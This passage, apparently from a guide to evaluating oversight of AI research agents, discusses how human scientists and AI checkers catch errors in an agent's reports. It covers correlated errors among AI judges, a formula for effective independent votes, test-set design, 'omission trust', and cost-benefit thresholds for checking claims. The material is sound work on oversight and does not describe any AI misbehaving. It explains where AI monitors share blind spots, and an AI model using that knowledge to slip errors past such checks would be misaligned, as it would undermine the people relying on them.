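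Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, assuming half the recommendations are wrong. If 20% were wrong, as in the agent's report, the figure would rise to about 60, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more right claims to reject by mistake. Anyone choosing a checker should redo this kind of calculation with a realistic error rate.

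### Shared mistakes

The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two checkers miss different errors. Suppose an AI agent makes 20 errors, of which a scientist misses 10 and an AI checker misses 6. If their misses are independent, about 3 errors get past both. If the scientist also missed all 6 of the errors the checker missed, 6 get past both. Their individual scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators have to record which errors each of them missed.

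AI models tend to miss the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies or families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.39, the result is 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they agreed. The whole panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

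This test counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also finds that AI judges are not fully independent. Ten of them provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, even when all ten agree.

Choosing a checker from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, two judges from the same family count as 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as 1.5. These numbers may differ for research claims. Giving the second checker different evidence, such as the raw data or the cited papers, seems likely to help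 more than changing the model, because a report alone contains little to check its claims against.

Evaluators can try out an AI checker on the same kind of test set that they use for scientists, with a few additions:

- Include errors that the research agent made by itself. A checker may catch most planted errors and still share the agent's own blind spots.
- Report hits and false alarms separately for each type of error.
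- Run the checker with the report alone and again with the records, to see how much it depends on each.
- Compare scientists alone, the checker alone and the two together, and list the errors that all of them miss.

The combination matters because a checker changes what scientists do. Suppose it flags 14 of the 20 wrong claims and 8 of the 80 right ones, and the scientist examines only those 22. If she judges them all correctly, 6 errors remain among the 78 claims that the checker passed, or about 8%, down from 20%. But if she skips sources she would otherwise have opened because the checker didn't flag the claims, she may miss some of those 6 errors that she would have caught alone. Karraz and Shahin call this omission trust, and evaluators can measure it by comparing how many of the unflagged claims she examines with and without the checker.

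### The cost of checking

An evaluation should report both the errors found and the hours spent checking, including time spent reading an AI checker's output and dismissing its false alarms. In the study by Queen and colleagues, the four reviewers without an audit agent spent up to four hours in total and found one planted error. The four with an audit agent also spent up to four hours in total and found 14, or about one every 17 minutes. These figures leave out the cost of running the audit agent and storing the records, which a fuller comparison would include.

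Checking can also cost a lot without improving accuracy. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per question, and the checked answers were no more accurate than the AI's own. At that rate, checking 100 claims would cost $1,750.

The comparison between scientists A and B changes if flagged claims are investigated rather than rejected, as we have assumed so far. Suppose an expert spends two hours resolving each flag and always reaches the right answer. False alarms then take time but no longer cause correct claims to be lost. A's 8 flags take 16 hours to resolve and B's 27 take 54. B's extra 38 hours catch 6 more errors, at a little over six hours each. B's approach is worthwhile if an error in the paper would take longer than that to deal with later, which seems likely for any claim that other researchers will build on.

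The same reasoning applies to a single check. It is worth doing if

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose opening a cited paper takes 10 minutes and exposes 90% of citation errors. If 20% of citations are wrong, checking them saves time on average when a missed error would waste more than about 56 minutes (10 / (0.9 × 0.2)). Rerunning an analysis might take 3 hours and expose half of the faults. If 20% of analyses are faulty, rerunning them saves time on average only when a missed fault would waste more than 30 hours.

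If the agent improves until only 2% of its citations are wrong, the threshold for opening a paper rises from 56 minutes to more than nine hours. A scientist who opens fewer papers after the agent improves may therefore be choosing sensibly, and evaluators shouldn't automatically mark her down. They should look at which claims she still checks. If she skips the background citations but opens the one paper her next experiment depends on, she is using her time well.
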